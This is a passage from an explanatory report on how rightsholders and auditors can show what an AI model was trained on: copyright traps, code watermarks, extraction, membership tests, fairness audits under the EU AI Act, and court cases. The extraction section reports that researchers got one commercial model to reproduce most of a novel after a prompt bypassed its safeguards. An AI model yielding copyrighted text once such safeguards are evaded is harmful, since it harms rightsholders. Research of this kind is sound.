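Traps are vulnerable to removal because they rely on repetition. Meeus and colleagues point out that most providers remove duplicate documents, which doesn't affect sentences repeated within a book. Removing repeated sequences would destroy exact copies of a trap, but it takes a lot of computing power on a large collection. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes using slightly varied copies instead. Online publishers can also hide traps in parts of a web page that readers don't see. Meeus and colleagues confirmed that a common web crawler collected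 one, though a provider that keeps only a page's visible text would lose it.

The RepoMark marks are harder to remove. Two filters designed to find manipulated training data removed marked and unmarked files at about the same rate, and the test still detected 78% of the projects after one filter and 87% after the other. When the provider renamed every variable likely to carry a mark, the test still detected 66 to 71%. The renaming also reduced the share of programming test problems that the model solved within 100 attempts each, from 15.2% to 12.8%.

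Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang tested the word-pair method by deleting words, substituting synonyms and inserting emojis at rates of 20 or 30%. In eight of nine experiments on one model, the p-value stayed below 0.01. They don't claim that the marks would survive complete rewriting, and earlier theoretical work suggests that no such mark can survive it.

### Extraction as evidence

An owner who never marked her work may still get strong evidence by extraction, getting the model to output a long passage of its training data word for word. Zhang and colleagues reject ordinary membership tests as proof but accept both extraction and randomly drawn canaries.

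The argument rests on how quickly small uncertainties multiply. If a model's loss on a passage of N tokens is L, the probability that it generates exactly that passage is

exp(−N · L)

If a model that never trained on the novel gives each correct next token a probability of 20%, it would produce a particular 50-token passage, about three sentences, with a probability of about 10⁻³⁵. Over a million attempts, the probability of producing it at least once would still be only about 10⁻²⁹. A model that has memorised the passage and gives each token a probability of 99% would produce the whole passage about 60% of the time.

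The calculation assumes that the passage is hard to predict, unlike a standard copyright notice or a list of the months. The tester should choose the passages in advance, leave them out of the prompt and turn off web search. Extraction has no exact false-positive rate, unlike a draw from 1,000 names, because nobody knows what probabilities the model would have given the passage if it hadn't been trained on the book. For a distinctive passage of 50 tokens or more, this uncertainty is too small to matter.

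An owner can combine the two methods. Meeus and colleagues describe an earlier kind of canary, a sentence about a credit card number that ends with nine random digits. A model that had not seen the sentence would have a one-in-a-billion chance of supplying the right digits on its first attempt.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) calculated such probabilities for passages from many books. They found that even the largest models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part, but that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter novel and *1984* almost completely.

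In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models available in 2025. They asked each model to continue a short passage, then repeatedly asked it to go on. Counting only long, nearly exact stretches, they recovered 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused until they found a prompt that bypassed its safeguards, then produced 95.8% of the book. GPT-4.1 took many more attempts and stopped after 4%.

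These results are convincing evidence that the providers trained on the text of the book. They don't show where the text came from. Copies and long quotations of Harry Potter are widespread on the web, so a provider could have collected a pirated copy, a licensed one or thousands of quotations. The extracted text might identify the source if it contained a misprint or a random marker found in only one edition.

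Failure to extract a book is very weak evidence that the model was not trained on it. Hayes and colleagues found that a model may not reproduce even the texts that a membership test correctly identifies as training data. A less famous novel probably appears in the training data only a few times, and the provider may block long quotations in the model's answers. Extraction therefore works best for famous books, whose use is hardest to trace to a particular copy.

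### Who can use each method

| Method | When the owner must act | What the tester needs from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright traps | Before release | Token probabilities |
| Two versions of each picture | Before release | Labels, or preferably probabilities |
| RepoMark | Before release | Token probabilities |
| Secret word pairs | Before release | 5,000 to 20,000 generated texts |
| Extraction | At any time | Generated text, or token probabilities |

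The novelist can mark her next book, but she can't mark copies of earlier books that a provider has already scraped. A new edition with a marker would only help against models trained on that edition. For older works, she has to rely on extraction, ordinary membership tests or the provider's records.

Marking suits owners who publish continually, such as news agencies, software developers and photographers. If a provider's crawler keeps returning, marks added today may be detectable in next year's model. A publisher could also put separately marked articles in a part of its site where robots.txt disallows crawling. A positive result for those articles would then suggest that the provider ignored the opt-out or got them from someone who did.

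The hiring company could mark its 2,000 minority records before training, but it wants a positive result and controls the training. It could train the model on the markers alone, without the records they were added to. An auditor who drew the markers at random could be confident that the model was trained on them, but would still need the company's training log to show that it was also trained on the records.

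## Supporting a claim that a model is fair

Proof that the hiring company trained on minority records is only the first step towards showing that its software is fair. The company would also have to show that those records made up an adequate share of the training data and were accurate and fairly labelled, and that the finished system treats the groups acceptably.

| What the provider must show | Evidence that bears on it | Duty in the Act |
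|---|---|---|
| It trained on minority records | A dataset tied to the model, or a membership test | None that asks for this directly |
| They made up an adequate share | Counts by group, compared with the people on whom the system will be used | Representative data, search for gaps (Article 10) |
| They were accurate and fairly labelled | A sample that somebody has read, past decisions by group | Rules on labelling, errors and assumptions (Article 10) |
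| The system treats the groups acceptably | Error rates by group on new applicants | Bias detection and mitigation (Article 10), accuracy for specific groups (Annex IV) |

A membership test can help only with the top row, because the EU AI Act's duties on representativeness and bias concern the other three. Article 10 allows a provider to meet the data standard with a combination of data sets, so a company with too few minority applications could add some from another source. It also specifically mentions biases that arise when a system's outputs influence its later inputs. If the company retrains its software on decisions the software helped to make, each wrongful rejection becomes a label that trains the next version to reject similar people. A membership test can correctly flag such a record as a member even though the record makes the software less fair.

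Including people's data in training can harm them. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) reports that training a model on a patient's past records also shifts its predictions on that patient's later records, including some made after the patient's health has changed. In some cases the model apparently relied on features of the patient instead of the disease, which could lead to a wrong diagnosis. Hiring software might similarly repeat an old rejection when the same person applies again, though this evidence comes only from medicine.

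### What three numbers show

Suppose a competitor trained its CV-sorter on 100,000 past applications, 8,000 of them from the minority. An auditor runs a membership test on those 8,000 records, and it flags 200 as training data. On new applicants, the software wrongly rejects 24% of qualified minority applicants and 12% of other qualified applicants.

The 8,000 records make up 8% of the training data. That share looks adequate if about 8% of the people who apply for jobs with the company's customers belong to the minority. The training-data figure comes from the company's records, so it is only as reliable as they are, and it doesn't show what past recruiters decided about those 8,000 people.

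The 200 flagged records are much harder to interpret. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the test would flag about 80 of the 8,000 even if the company had used none of them. A count of 200 is far above that, so it is good evidence that the company used some. With a true-positive rate of 20%, the test should have flagged 1,600 if the company had used them all. An auditor who trusted both rates could estimate the number of members, m, from

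0.20 · m + 0.01 · (8,000 − m) = 200

which gives about 630. But if the test finds only 2.5% of minority members, 200 is what the auditor should expect when the company used all 8,000. If the real false-positive rate for these records is 2.5%, 200 is what the auditor should expect when the company used none.

The two error rates are the only figures in the example that measure how the software treats people. Out of 1,000 qualified applicants from each group, it rejects 240 from the minority and 120 from the rest. A company can't justify that difference by showing that the minority made up an adequate share of the training data, or by citing a positive membership test. The Act sets no maximum for this gap, but once the high-risk duties apply, a company that finds such a bias must take appropriate measures against it.

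The apparent size of the gap depends on the measure. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues, 2026) uses several common ones. The equal opportunity difference compares how often qualified people from each group are accepted, here 76% and 88%, a gap of 12 percentage points. The average odds difference is the mean of that gap and the gap in how often unqualified people are accepted. If the software wrongly accepts 10% of unqualified applicants from both groups, the average odds difference is only 6 points. An auditor should therefore ask for each group's error rates and the number of applicants used to calculate each rate.

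### Why tests find some groups more easily

The records that a membership test flags are not a random sample of the training data. *Privacy for All* (2020) was an early attempt to measure whether membership tests succeed more often for some demographic groups. Knolle, Menten and colleagues reported in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (2026) that the tests succeeded disproportionately often for patients from underrepresented groups, whether grouped by disease, self-reported race, insurance, sex or imaging method. The number of easily detected patients also rose substantially with model capacity.

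Suleymanov and colleagues found a similar pattern in the kind of tabular data that banks and employers use. They split each of six public datasets, on subjects such as credit, bank marketing and law school admissions, into four groups by a protected attribute and by outcome. In a credit dataset, for example, the groups were older people with good credit, older people with bad credit, younger people with good credit and younger people with bad credit. They trained decision trees, random forests and neural networks, ran three membership tests, and averaged the results over 20 runs. The smallest groups were consistently the easiest to detect. This depended on size, since a large group was harder to detect even when it was the disadvantaged one.

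Their explanation is that each record contributes more to what a model learns about a small group. If a group has n records, the change in the model's score for one of them when the developer leaves it out is roughly

Δ ≈ c / n

where c depends on the record and the model. Halving the group doubles the trace that each remaining record leaves. The derivation assumes a simple model and groups that differ enough to affect it largely separately, so it explains the direction of the effect better than its exact size.

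This distorts any attempt to estimate a group's share from the records a test flags. Let s be the minority's true share of the training data, and let the test find a fraction tₘ of minority members and tₒ of other members. The minority's share of the correctly flagged records is

s · tₘ / (s · tₘ + (1 − s) · tₒ)

If 8% of 100,000 training records come from a minority group, and a membership test detects 30% of those records but only 15% of the others, it flags 2,400 minority records and 13,800 others. The minority then appears to make up 14.8% of the data, nearly double its real share.

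The error is worst when a group is badly underrepresented, which is when an auditor most needs an accurate estimate. Suppose the company had used only 2,000 minority records among its 100,000, and the test found 60% of them because the group was so small. It would flag 1,200 minority records and 14,700 others, so minority records would make up 7.5% of those flagged. The auditor would conclude that the group had nearly the 8% share it should have, when it actually had 2%.

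An auditor could correct for this by measuring the true-positive rate separately for each group. This requires records from both groups that are known to be in the training data, and a provider that can supply those can usually supply the group counts too. Records from minority groups are also not always easier to detect. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, tested chest X-ray classifiers built on existing image models. For each set-up, they trained 200 classifiers, each on a random half of 10,500 patients, to compare the classifiers' outputs for the same patient with and without that patient's data in training.

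The researchers tested whether patients are easier to detect when the image model can more clearly infer their sex, race or age from their X-rays. In all 72 comparisons on the main dataset, the relationship was weak enough to treat as zero. The patients who were easier to detect had many findings, rare findings, or images unlike anyone else's, but these and the other features examined left most of the variation in detectability unexplained. A minority whose CVs look much like everyone else's may therefore be no easier to detect. It may even be harder to detect if the auditor has no similar records for training comparison models.

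Differences in how many records people have can also distort the results. When Askari and Golnari scored each patient by their most detectable image, patients with more images seemed far more exposed. Most of this effect disappeared when they used each patient's average score or the score of one random image. An auditor who counts an applicant as covered if any of her applications tests positive will likewise overstate the coverage of groups whose members apply more often.

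#### Detection can be a warning sign

A model overfits a group when it fits that group's training records closely but does poorly on new ones. *Effects of Differential Privacy and Data Skewness on Membership Inference Vulnerability* (2019) describes this as a double disadvantage for minorities, because the model is less accurate for them and a membership test detects their records more easily. The paper illustrates the point with only a few images, but the mechanism is plausible and fits the later results on small groups. If minority records are unusually easy to detect, this is a sign that the software memorised those applicants and will do poorly on new ones, though the company may present it as proof of inclusion.

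Correcting a bias can also weaken the evidence of inclusion. Reweighing, a common method, gives records from underrepresented groups more weight in training. Suleymanov and colleagues found that reweighing often made minority records somewhat harder to detect, probably because the model had learned the group better. A company that corrected a bias this way might therefore get fewer positive results on membership tests than one that did nothing.

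A provider can get more positive results from a membership test by training the model for longer, without improving the product. Askari and Golnari trained the same classifier for 5 and for 30 passes through the data. Its AUC for diagnosing new patients was 0.770 in both cases, but the membership test's AUC rose from 0.694 to 0.907. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the share of members the test found rose from 2.5% to 12.6%.

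### What Article 4a permits

A company has to know which group each applicant belongs to before it can find out that its software rejects 24% of one group and 12% of another. EU law gives its strictest protection to special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin, health, religion, political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so a company can compare men with women, or older with younger applicants, under the ordinary data protection rules.

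The original Act gave only providers of high-risk systems a legal basis for using special categories of personal data to address bias. The EU AI Act's *Article 4a* replaced that provision in July 2026 and covers more companies. Providers of high-risk systems may use such data to meet their duties under Article 10. Deployers of those systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, may use it if a possible bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The article does not require this second group to look for bias.

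In the hiring case, the company that sells the CV-sorter, the employers that use it and the developer of the underlying general-purpose model could all rely on the article. According to the amendment's recitals, bias can also occur in other systems, such as tools that assess applications for public permits, and can result from a deployer's actions. An employer might, for instance, set a cut-off score that excludes far more minority applicants than the provider's tests suggested.

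All these companies may use the data only where this is strictly necessary. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection bodies had asked in January 2026 for that limit and for a clearly defined scope. A company must also meet six conditions:

- It can't do the job effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
- It limits re-use of the data by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
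- It controls and documents access, and only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data.
- It gives no other party access.
- It deletes the data once it no longer needs them to correct the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- It records why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

To address the condition about other data, a company could make up pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and see whether the software ranks them differently. This can reveal a reaction to names without using anyone's ethnic origin, but it can't show whether the software undervalues real careers that are more common in the minority, such as those that include work in a family business or a degree from abroad. A company that has tried the artificial pairs first, and recorded what they missed, has a much better argument for using real data.

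The ban on access by other parties makes a private audit awkward. The auditor can write the analysis and let the company run it on its own machines, so only the totals leave the company. But the auditor has to trust that the company ran the right program on the right records.

After deleting the applicants' ethnic origin, the company can still use totals that identify nobody, such as a table showing 120 wrongful rejections among 500 qualified minority applicants. But the next version of the software may have a new bias, and the company would need fresh data to measure it.

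### Measuring error rates by group

The most direct evidence for fairness comes from testing the software on applicants whose data the company kept out of training. The company needs to know each applicant's group and have a sound judgment of whether they were qualified, so that it can count the software's errors for each group. The test takes little computing power, but it is hard to get enough applicants and sound judgments.

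The number of applicants in the smaller group largely determines how precise the result is. Suppose the company tests 5,000 qualified applicants from the majority and 500 from the minority, and finds the 12% and 24% error rates. The gap is 12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8 to 16. With only 50 minority applicants, the interval would run from about 0 to 24, so the company could hardly tell a serious bias from chance.

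If the company relies on past recruiters' judgments of who was qualified, it will measure whether the software agrees with the recruiters. Suppose 1,000 minority applicants were qualified, but recruiters recognised only 700 of them. Software that accepts 630 of those 700 and rejects the 300 the recruiters missed will appear to reject 10% of qualified minority applicants, when it actually rejects 37%. Independent assessors who don't know the applicants' group can reduce this problem, though they cost money and can share the recruiters' prejudices.

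Askari and Golnari's results show why a membership test can't replace this measurement. They altered the image data so that a simple model could no longer predict a patient's sex, race or age from it, then trained the classifiers again. Before the change, one set of classifiers wrongly labelled sick patients under 40 as healthy 16.7 percentage points more often than sick patients in the largest age group. Afterwards the gap was 5.4 points. The membership test's AUC was 0.698 before the change and 0.700 after, so an auditor who looked only at that test would have missed the improvement.

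The same change shows why the company has to measure every group. The classifiers had made this error 2.7 points less often for patients aged 80 and over than for the largest age group, but after the change they made it 3.5 points more often. Suleymanov and colleagues found larger shifts in tabular data, where methods meant to improve fairness changed overall accuracy by no more than 1 to 3% but changed accuracy for individual groups by up to 33%.

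A small gap can also hide poor performance. Software that wrongly rejects 60% of qualified applicants from each group has no gap, but it isn't worth buying. Suleymanov and colleagues trained some models with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single record has much influence. This made most groups very hard to detect and often narrowed the gaps between them. This was partly because the models had become worse for everyone. For random forests trained on the bank data, accuracy fell by 35 to 40 points for people with a favourable outcome.

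### Proving the composition of a dataset

An authority with direct access to the data can get the best evidence on share and labelling, and this takes mainly staff time. Other auditors usually lack that access, so researchers have looked for ways to prove what a dataset contains without revealing it.

*Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2023) proposes property attestation. The provider proves a statement about the whole dataset, such as that at least 8% of its records come from a given group, without revealing the records. The paper combines a statistical test, which infers the property from the model, with cryptographic methods that are more reliable but require more computation. The hardware attestation of Chantasantitam and colleagues is another option.

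Counting 100,000 records takes far less computation than proving a whole training run, so a small company could produce this evidence. It would also help an auditor who cannot access the data because of Article 4a, since the auditor could rely on the signed or proved total instead of trusting the company's own arithmetic.

The proof doesn't establish that the entries it counts are genuine or accurate. A company could mark majority applicants as belonging to the minority, invent CVs, or include the same 500 people 16 times to reach 8,000, and the proof would still confirm the total. A proof can rule out some of this, for instance by showing that no two records are identical, but someone outside the company has to check where the records came from. Even an accurate total doesn't show whether the labels are fair.

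### Zero-knowledge proofs of fairness

A company can also prove its model's error rates without revealing the model or the applicants. It commits to the model's weights and to a test set, proves that the software's decisions on the test set come from those weights, and proves that the error rates differ between groups by less than, say, 5 points. If customers can check that the software they use has the same weights, the company can't sell a different model from the one it showed the auditor.

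The time needed for such a proof depends mainly on the size of the model and the number of applicants. Xia and colleagues' survey gives a rate of almost 15 minutes for each answer from a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a test on 2,000 applicants would take about three weeks. A small classifier needs far less computation, so this kind of proof suits a simple CV-sorter much better than one built on a large language model.

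A valid proof can still rest on an unrepresentative test set. The company could pick minority applicants with such outstanding CVs that any software would accept nearly all of them, and truthfully prove that its software rejects only 1% of each group. The auditor can prevent this by choosing the test set after the company has committed to its weights. The test applicants should also come from the places and kinds of job for which customers use the software.

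The same kind of model can have different biases on different data. Askari and Golnari repeated their experiments on a second collection of X-rays from another source. On that collection, the classifiers labelled sick patients aged 60 to 80 as healthy less often than sick patients aged 40 to 60, by 5.7 to 9.8 percentage points. The researchers chose not to combine the fairness results from the two collections. Similarly, a proof that a model is fair to applicants in France would be little evidence that it is fair to a Polish employer's applicants.

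### Exposing a false claim of coverage

Evidence about inclusion is better used to refute a provider's claim that it covered a group than to support a claim that its model is fair. If the provider says it trained on every application its customers received in 2026, minority applicants can give an auditor copies of their own applications to test, perhaps through a trade union or an equality organisation. The auditor doesn't need the provider's sensitive data to do this.

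Suppose 300 minority applicants and 300 others take part. The test has a false-positive rate of 1% and finds 20% of members, so it should flag about 60 people in each group if the company's statement is true. It flags 58 of the others and 4 from the minority. Chance can't plausibly explain the difference, and 4 is close to the 3 false positives the auditor should expect if the company had left out the minority's applications.

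Membership tests tend to detect small groups more easily, which strengthens this result because the group's size is unlikely to explain such a low count. Comparing the two groups on the same model also helps rule out some innocent explanations, because a privacy technique that hid the minority's records would normally hide many of the others too. The auditor would still have to consider whether the company had processed the minority's applications differently, for example by translating them, and whether somebody had planted text to suppress the result. Mangaokar and colleagues showed that this is possible for language models.

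The result would give the company a specific claim to defend, but it would not show that the software is unfair, since the software might treat these applicants well without having trained on their records. If the company had published a dated commitment to its dataset and kept the hashes, it could show whether each of the 300 applicants' applications was in the dataset.

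## Presenting the evidence to a regulator or a court

A test result too weak to prove that a provider used a book for training may still be enough for a regulator or court to require the provider to disclose its records. How strong the result has to be depends on who receives it and what each side has to prove.

### Complaining to the AI Office

The AI Office accepts reports through three routes, all of which were in place when enforcement began in August 2026. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* compares them.

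| Route | Who may use it | What it covers | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint tool (Article 85) | Individuals and organisations | AI systems that only the AI Office supervises | No |
| Downstream channel (Article 89(2)) | Companies that build AI systems on another provider's general-purpose model | Duties of model providers, including the public summary and copyright policy | No |
| Whistleblower tool | People professionally connected to a provider | Breaches by providers that the AI Office supervises | Yes |

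A novelist who thinks a public summary is false can't file a complaint through the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*, which excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, the articles that set out the duties of providers of general-purpose models. She can still write to the AI Office, though her letter would not have the status of a formal complaint. The Office may investigate on its own initiative under recital 162 of the Act, as reproduced by SpringLex (2024).

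A news agency that sells a summarising tool built on the model could use the downstream channel. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires the agency to explain why it qualifies and give enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach. The Commission encourages supporting evidence, which could include a test result. The agency would be complaining about its supplier under its own name, and PPC Land notes that the supplier can see the file when it defends itself.

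An employee who saw the provider add a pirated collection to its training data could give the AI Office better evidence than any outside test. The EU's whistleblower tool for the AI Act dates from November 2025, but the law protects people who report under the Act from retaliation only from 2 August 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*.

A complainant has to give the AI Office a good reason to use its power to request records, but doesn't have to prove the breach. The provider must answer any request truthfully, and the Commission has to establish the breach before it can fine the provider for a false summary.

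Suppose a company runs a customer-service chatbot on a licensed model whose provider stated in its summary that it did not train on users' conversations. The company's software gave each conversation a random reference number. The company takes 40 old conversations, draws a second random number for each, and compares the model's loss on the two versions. The loss is lower with the real number in 31 of the 40. If the model had never learned from these conversations, a result at least this extreme would occur about once in 2,900 tests.

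This is a strong complaint because the result contradicts a specific answer in the summary and the random numbers give the test a known false-positive rate. The company should still say who else had copies of the conversations. It can then suggest a specific request, such as one for all records of training data taken from that product in a given period.

### Getting the records through a court

Copyright disputes go to national courts, where the rightsholder normally has to prove that the provider used her work. The EU's enforcement directive (2004/48/EC) helps her obtain evidence that the provider holds.

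Under Article 6 of the directive, a court may order the opposing party to produce evidence it controls if the applicant specifies that evidence and presents reasonably available evidence sufficient to support her claims. The court must protect confidential information, for instance by letting only an independent expert see the data.

The directive doesn't set an error rate for the first condition, so national judges have to decide whether a membership test is enough. A positive test is more persuasive together with other evidence, such as visits by the provider's crawler in the novelist's server logs or a mention of purchased books in the public summary. If the test's false-positive rate is unknown, the novelist should say so. The unknown rate need not defeat her request, because she is asking for the means to prove her claim.

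The second condition favours narrow requests, because a judge may refuse a demand for all the training data as excessive. The novelist could instead ask for the provider's index of acquired books, its filtering logs for those books, and a search of the final dataset for 20 distinctive sentences from her novel. The search should allow for small differences in the text, such as scanning errors.

Article 7 lets a court order measures to preserve evidence before the lawsuit begins, which matters because the Act doesn't set a general retention period for datasets. The court can do this without hearing the provider first if there is a demonstrable risk that the provider will destroy the evidence. The applicant may have to provide security, and must start proceedings within the period the court sets or, if it sets none, within 20 working days or 31 calendar days, whichever is longer. If the court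 later finds no infringement, it may order the applicant to compensate the provider.

In *The New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI in the United States, the newspaper's lawyers searched training data on computers that OpenAI had set up for them. In November 2024 they told the court that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally erased some of their results. A court order for such a search should therefore cover the search results and logs as well as the dataset.

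Ertan and colleagues are more pessimistic about access. They model a copyright case as an exchange between a prosecutor who runs a membership test, an accused developer who may have rewritten the text before training, and a judge who can't see the training data. They consider a test reliable enough for this setting only if its score barely changes when a text is reworded without changing its meaning. They fine-tuned an open 3-billion-parameter model on original and paraphrased texts from five collections and ran nine tests. The tests detected some of the original texts, but their performance fell sharply when the model had learned from paraphrases. The researchers conclude that such tests are insufficient on their own.

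That conclusion is sound, but a judge who can order disclosure is in a better position than the judge in their model. A provider that rewrites a novel must first copy it, and the original file, the rewriting program and its logs may all survive. That copying may matter legally even if the model was trained only on the paraphrase. Inspecting the provider's records might reveal the earlier copy, which testing the model can't do.

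### How courts have established use

Judges have so far relied on documents, admissions, public datasets and the text that models produce. No court is known to have relied on a membership test to find that a provider trained on a particular work.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US federal court held in 2025 that training on books was fair use, an exception in American copyright law. According to Ertan and colleagues, the court relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions, and considered no technical analysis of the model's behaviour. The plaintiffs didn't need a test because the company's own records showed how it had acquired the books. The case is therefore little guide to how a court would treat a provider that denies the allegations and has kept poor records.

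In 2024, the Hamburg Regional Court decided a case brought by a photographer who could point to his picture's entry in LAION-5B, a public index of images and captions used to train image generators. The dispute was about whether the organisation that built the index had been allowed to download the picture, and the court ruled that it had. Because the lawsuit concerned the making of the dataset, the photographer didn't have to show that any particular model had learned from his picture.

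In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German society that manages music rights, against OpenAI. OpenAI's models had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple questions. The judges compared the output with the original lyrics and concluded that the texts were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence, which is essentially the reasoning behind extraction. They held that the models themselves contained copies.

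The first generative AI case before the EU's highest court shows how a claim can fail for lack of evidence. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news portals, sued Google over its chatbot Gemini, alleging that Google had trained Gemini's models on the portals' articles and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. Its example was an answer to a user who asked for a summary of an article about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. As Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, Gemini described a 25-metre pool and critics' objections, neither of which was in the article.

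That answer is poor evidence of training. The user's question already named the singer's plan, the dolphins and the lake, so Gemini could have made up the rest. Even an accurate summary would not have shown that Google had trained on the article, because Gemini can look up web pages while it answers.

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026) found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained its models on the articles. On 3 November, he therefore advised the court to treat the questions about training as hypothetical and not to answer them. He did accept that the chatbot had presumably used the articles to answer users. Hong reported for Courthouse News that Google's lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that a statistical system can't completely rule out reproducing text, but said there was no evidence of it in this case.

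The opinion doesn't bind the judges, who have yet to rule. If they follow it, they won't answer the question about training in this case, and later claimants will have a strong reason to gather evidence of use before they sue.

Proving that the provider used her book may not be enough for the novelist to win. Szpunar also considered the training questions in case the court decides to answer them. As summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he thinks the EU's exception for text and data mining generally permits training. The novelist would then also have to address the exception's conditions, such as whether the provider had lawful access to her book and whether she had reserved her rights in time. A membership test can't establish either, because it doesn't show where a copy came from or when the provider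 made it.

A membership test also cannot show where the training took place. In Britain, Getty Images dropped its claim that Stability AI had infringed copyright by training an image generator, because it lacked evidence that the training had happened there.

### Proposals to presume use

Two parliaments have proposed requiring AI providers, in some cases, to prove that they did not use a work. One is the European Parliament, whose March 2026 resolution called for a rebuttable presumption that a provider used a protected work if the provider has not fully met its transparency obligations. The resolution isn't binding, and Parliament can't formally propose an EU law, since that is the Commission's role.

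The French proposal, a bill by Senator Laure Darcos, passed the Senate unanimously in April 2026. Its single article applies to civil disputes. Under the text quoted in Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026), a court would presume that a provider used a protected work if something about the system's development, deployment or output makes such use plausible. The provider could still prove that it did not use the work.

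The bill isn't law. The National Assembly failed to examine it on 11 June, which led the authors' society LaScam to complain that politicians had abandoned it. The Assembly's culture committee adopted a compromise amendment on 18 November, as Burnod (2026) reports in *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*. The next day, the full Assembly again ran out of time before reaching the bill. If the Assembly passes an amended version, it will have to return to the Senate.

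Supporters of a presumption can point to the imbalance between the parties. The provider knows what it trained on, or could have recorded it, while the novelist has only a finished model and a vague public summary. The provider can also create evidence far more easily, by hashing its dataset before training, than she can by testing the model afterwards.

*Présomption d'utilisation* (Journal du Net, 2026) argues against the bill on the grounds that providers cannot prove a negative, as it would require, and that it would lead to more lawsuits and penalise French AI companies. The French developer Mistral and the trade body AFNUM also oppose the bill, according to *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d'auteur* (Satellifacts, 2026). Industry representatives have warned that some models could be withdrawn from France, but *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?* (Boero, 2026) notes that they gave no examples.

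The objection about negative proof is partly right, because a provider can't prove that there were no secret training runs, and a small company that fine-tunes a licensed model may know almost nothing about its supplier's data. But a civil court doesn't have to demand certainty, and could accept a dated commitment to the dataset, a search of that dataset for the novel and close copies, and a log that links the dataset to the model on sale. A provider that kept these records would have a serious defence, but one that trained its model years ago without keeping them may be unable to reconstruct them.

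The less evidence a court needs to find use "plausible", the greater the risk of more lawsuits. Suppose a collecting society tests 100,000 works using a test with a 1% false-positive rate. It should expect about 1,000 positive results even if the provider used none of the works. If each result were enough to trigger the presumption, the provider would have to answer about 1,000 unfounded claims. Courts could reduce this problem by asking for a test with a known false-positive rate, or for separate evidence that the provider had access to the work.

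A presumption would make records more important than tests for both sides. The rightsholder would need only enough evidence to make use plausible, and would have little reason to pay for hundreds of comparison models. The provider would need records of what it trained on to rebut the presumption. A low test score wouldn't be enough, because tests miss many members. Under the European Parliament's version, the rightsholder might not need a test, since a gap in the provider's disclosures could trigger the presumption.

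The presumption would cover only whether the provider used the work. A provider that lost on that point could still rely on a licence or on the text and data mining exception. It would need records for those defences too, such as the date it copied a site and the site's robots.txt file on that date.

### Measuring how much a model leaks

Membership tests are best suited to data protection, where a developer uses them to measure how much its own model reveals about the people in its training data. The developer knows which records it trained on and can hold back similar records at random, so it can measure the false-positive rate properly.

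The legal question is whether a model trained on personal data is itself anonymous. If it is, EU data protection law doesn't apply to the model as such. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, said in Opinion 28/2024 that such models are not always anonymous and that authorities should decide case by case. The Board adopted the opinion in December 2024 at the request of the Irish authority.

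For a model to count as anonymous, the risk that somebody directly extracts personal data about people in the training set must be insignificant, as must the risk that somebody obtains such data, deliberately or not, by querying the model. The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The developer must demonstrate that the risks are low, and the Board's list of possible tests includes resistance to membership inference, extraction and data reconstruction attacks.

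Suppose the hiring company wants to give customers copies of its CV-sorter and claims that the model contains no personal data. It could test 5,000 applicants from the training set and 5,000 it had randomly left out. If the best test flags 12% of the first group and 0.1% of the second, the company's claim would be hard to defend, because an outsider with a similar test could learn that particular people had applied for jobs through the company's customers.

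If a company presents a strong positive membership test result to show that it trained on minority applicants' records, a data protection authority can use the same result against it, as evidence that the model reveals who those applicants were.

#### Why a failed attack is weak proof of safety

Although a successful attack proves that a model leaks, a developer can't rule out a leak by showing that one attack failed. For example, a developer that had tried only the simple loss score on the image classifiers Carlini and colleagues tested would have missed the leak that LiRA found.

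LiRA's results depend on how many comparison models the tester trains. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (Dodd, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which the attack on a language model was still improving with 256 comparison models. An authority should therefore ask how many the developer trained, and whether a determined attacker could train more.

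Dodd and colleagues propose an estimate that takes less compute, for developers that can't run LiRA. Training lowers the model's loss on difficult items, so few training items have a very high loss, while many unused ones still do. The developer finds a loss that almost no training item exceeds and measures the share of unused items above it. The larger that share, the more members LiRA is likely to find. Across ten types of image classifier and four datasets, this estimate of LiRA's true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% had a typical error of 3.6 percentage points. For five language models with up to 1 billion parameters, an estimate based on the loss score's AUC had a typical error of 1.8 points.

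The estimate is accurate enough to compare several versions of a model and discard the ones that leak most. It is too coarse to certify a version as anonymous, because the true rate could be 2 or 3% even when the estimate is zero. Among the hiring company's 80,000 applicants, a rate of 2% would mean an attacker could correctly flag 1,600 people.

Differential privacy gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on any particular attack. If a model meets the standard with parameters ε and δ, every membership test on a single record satisfies

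TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

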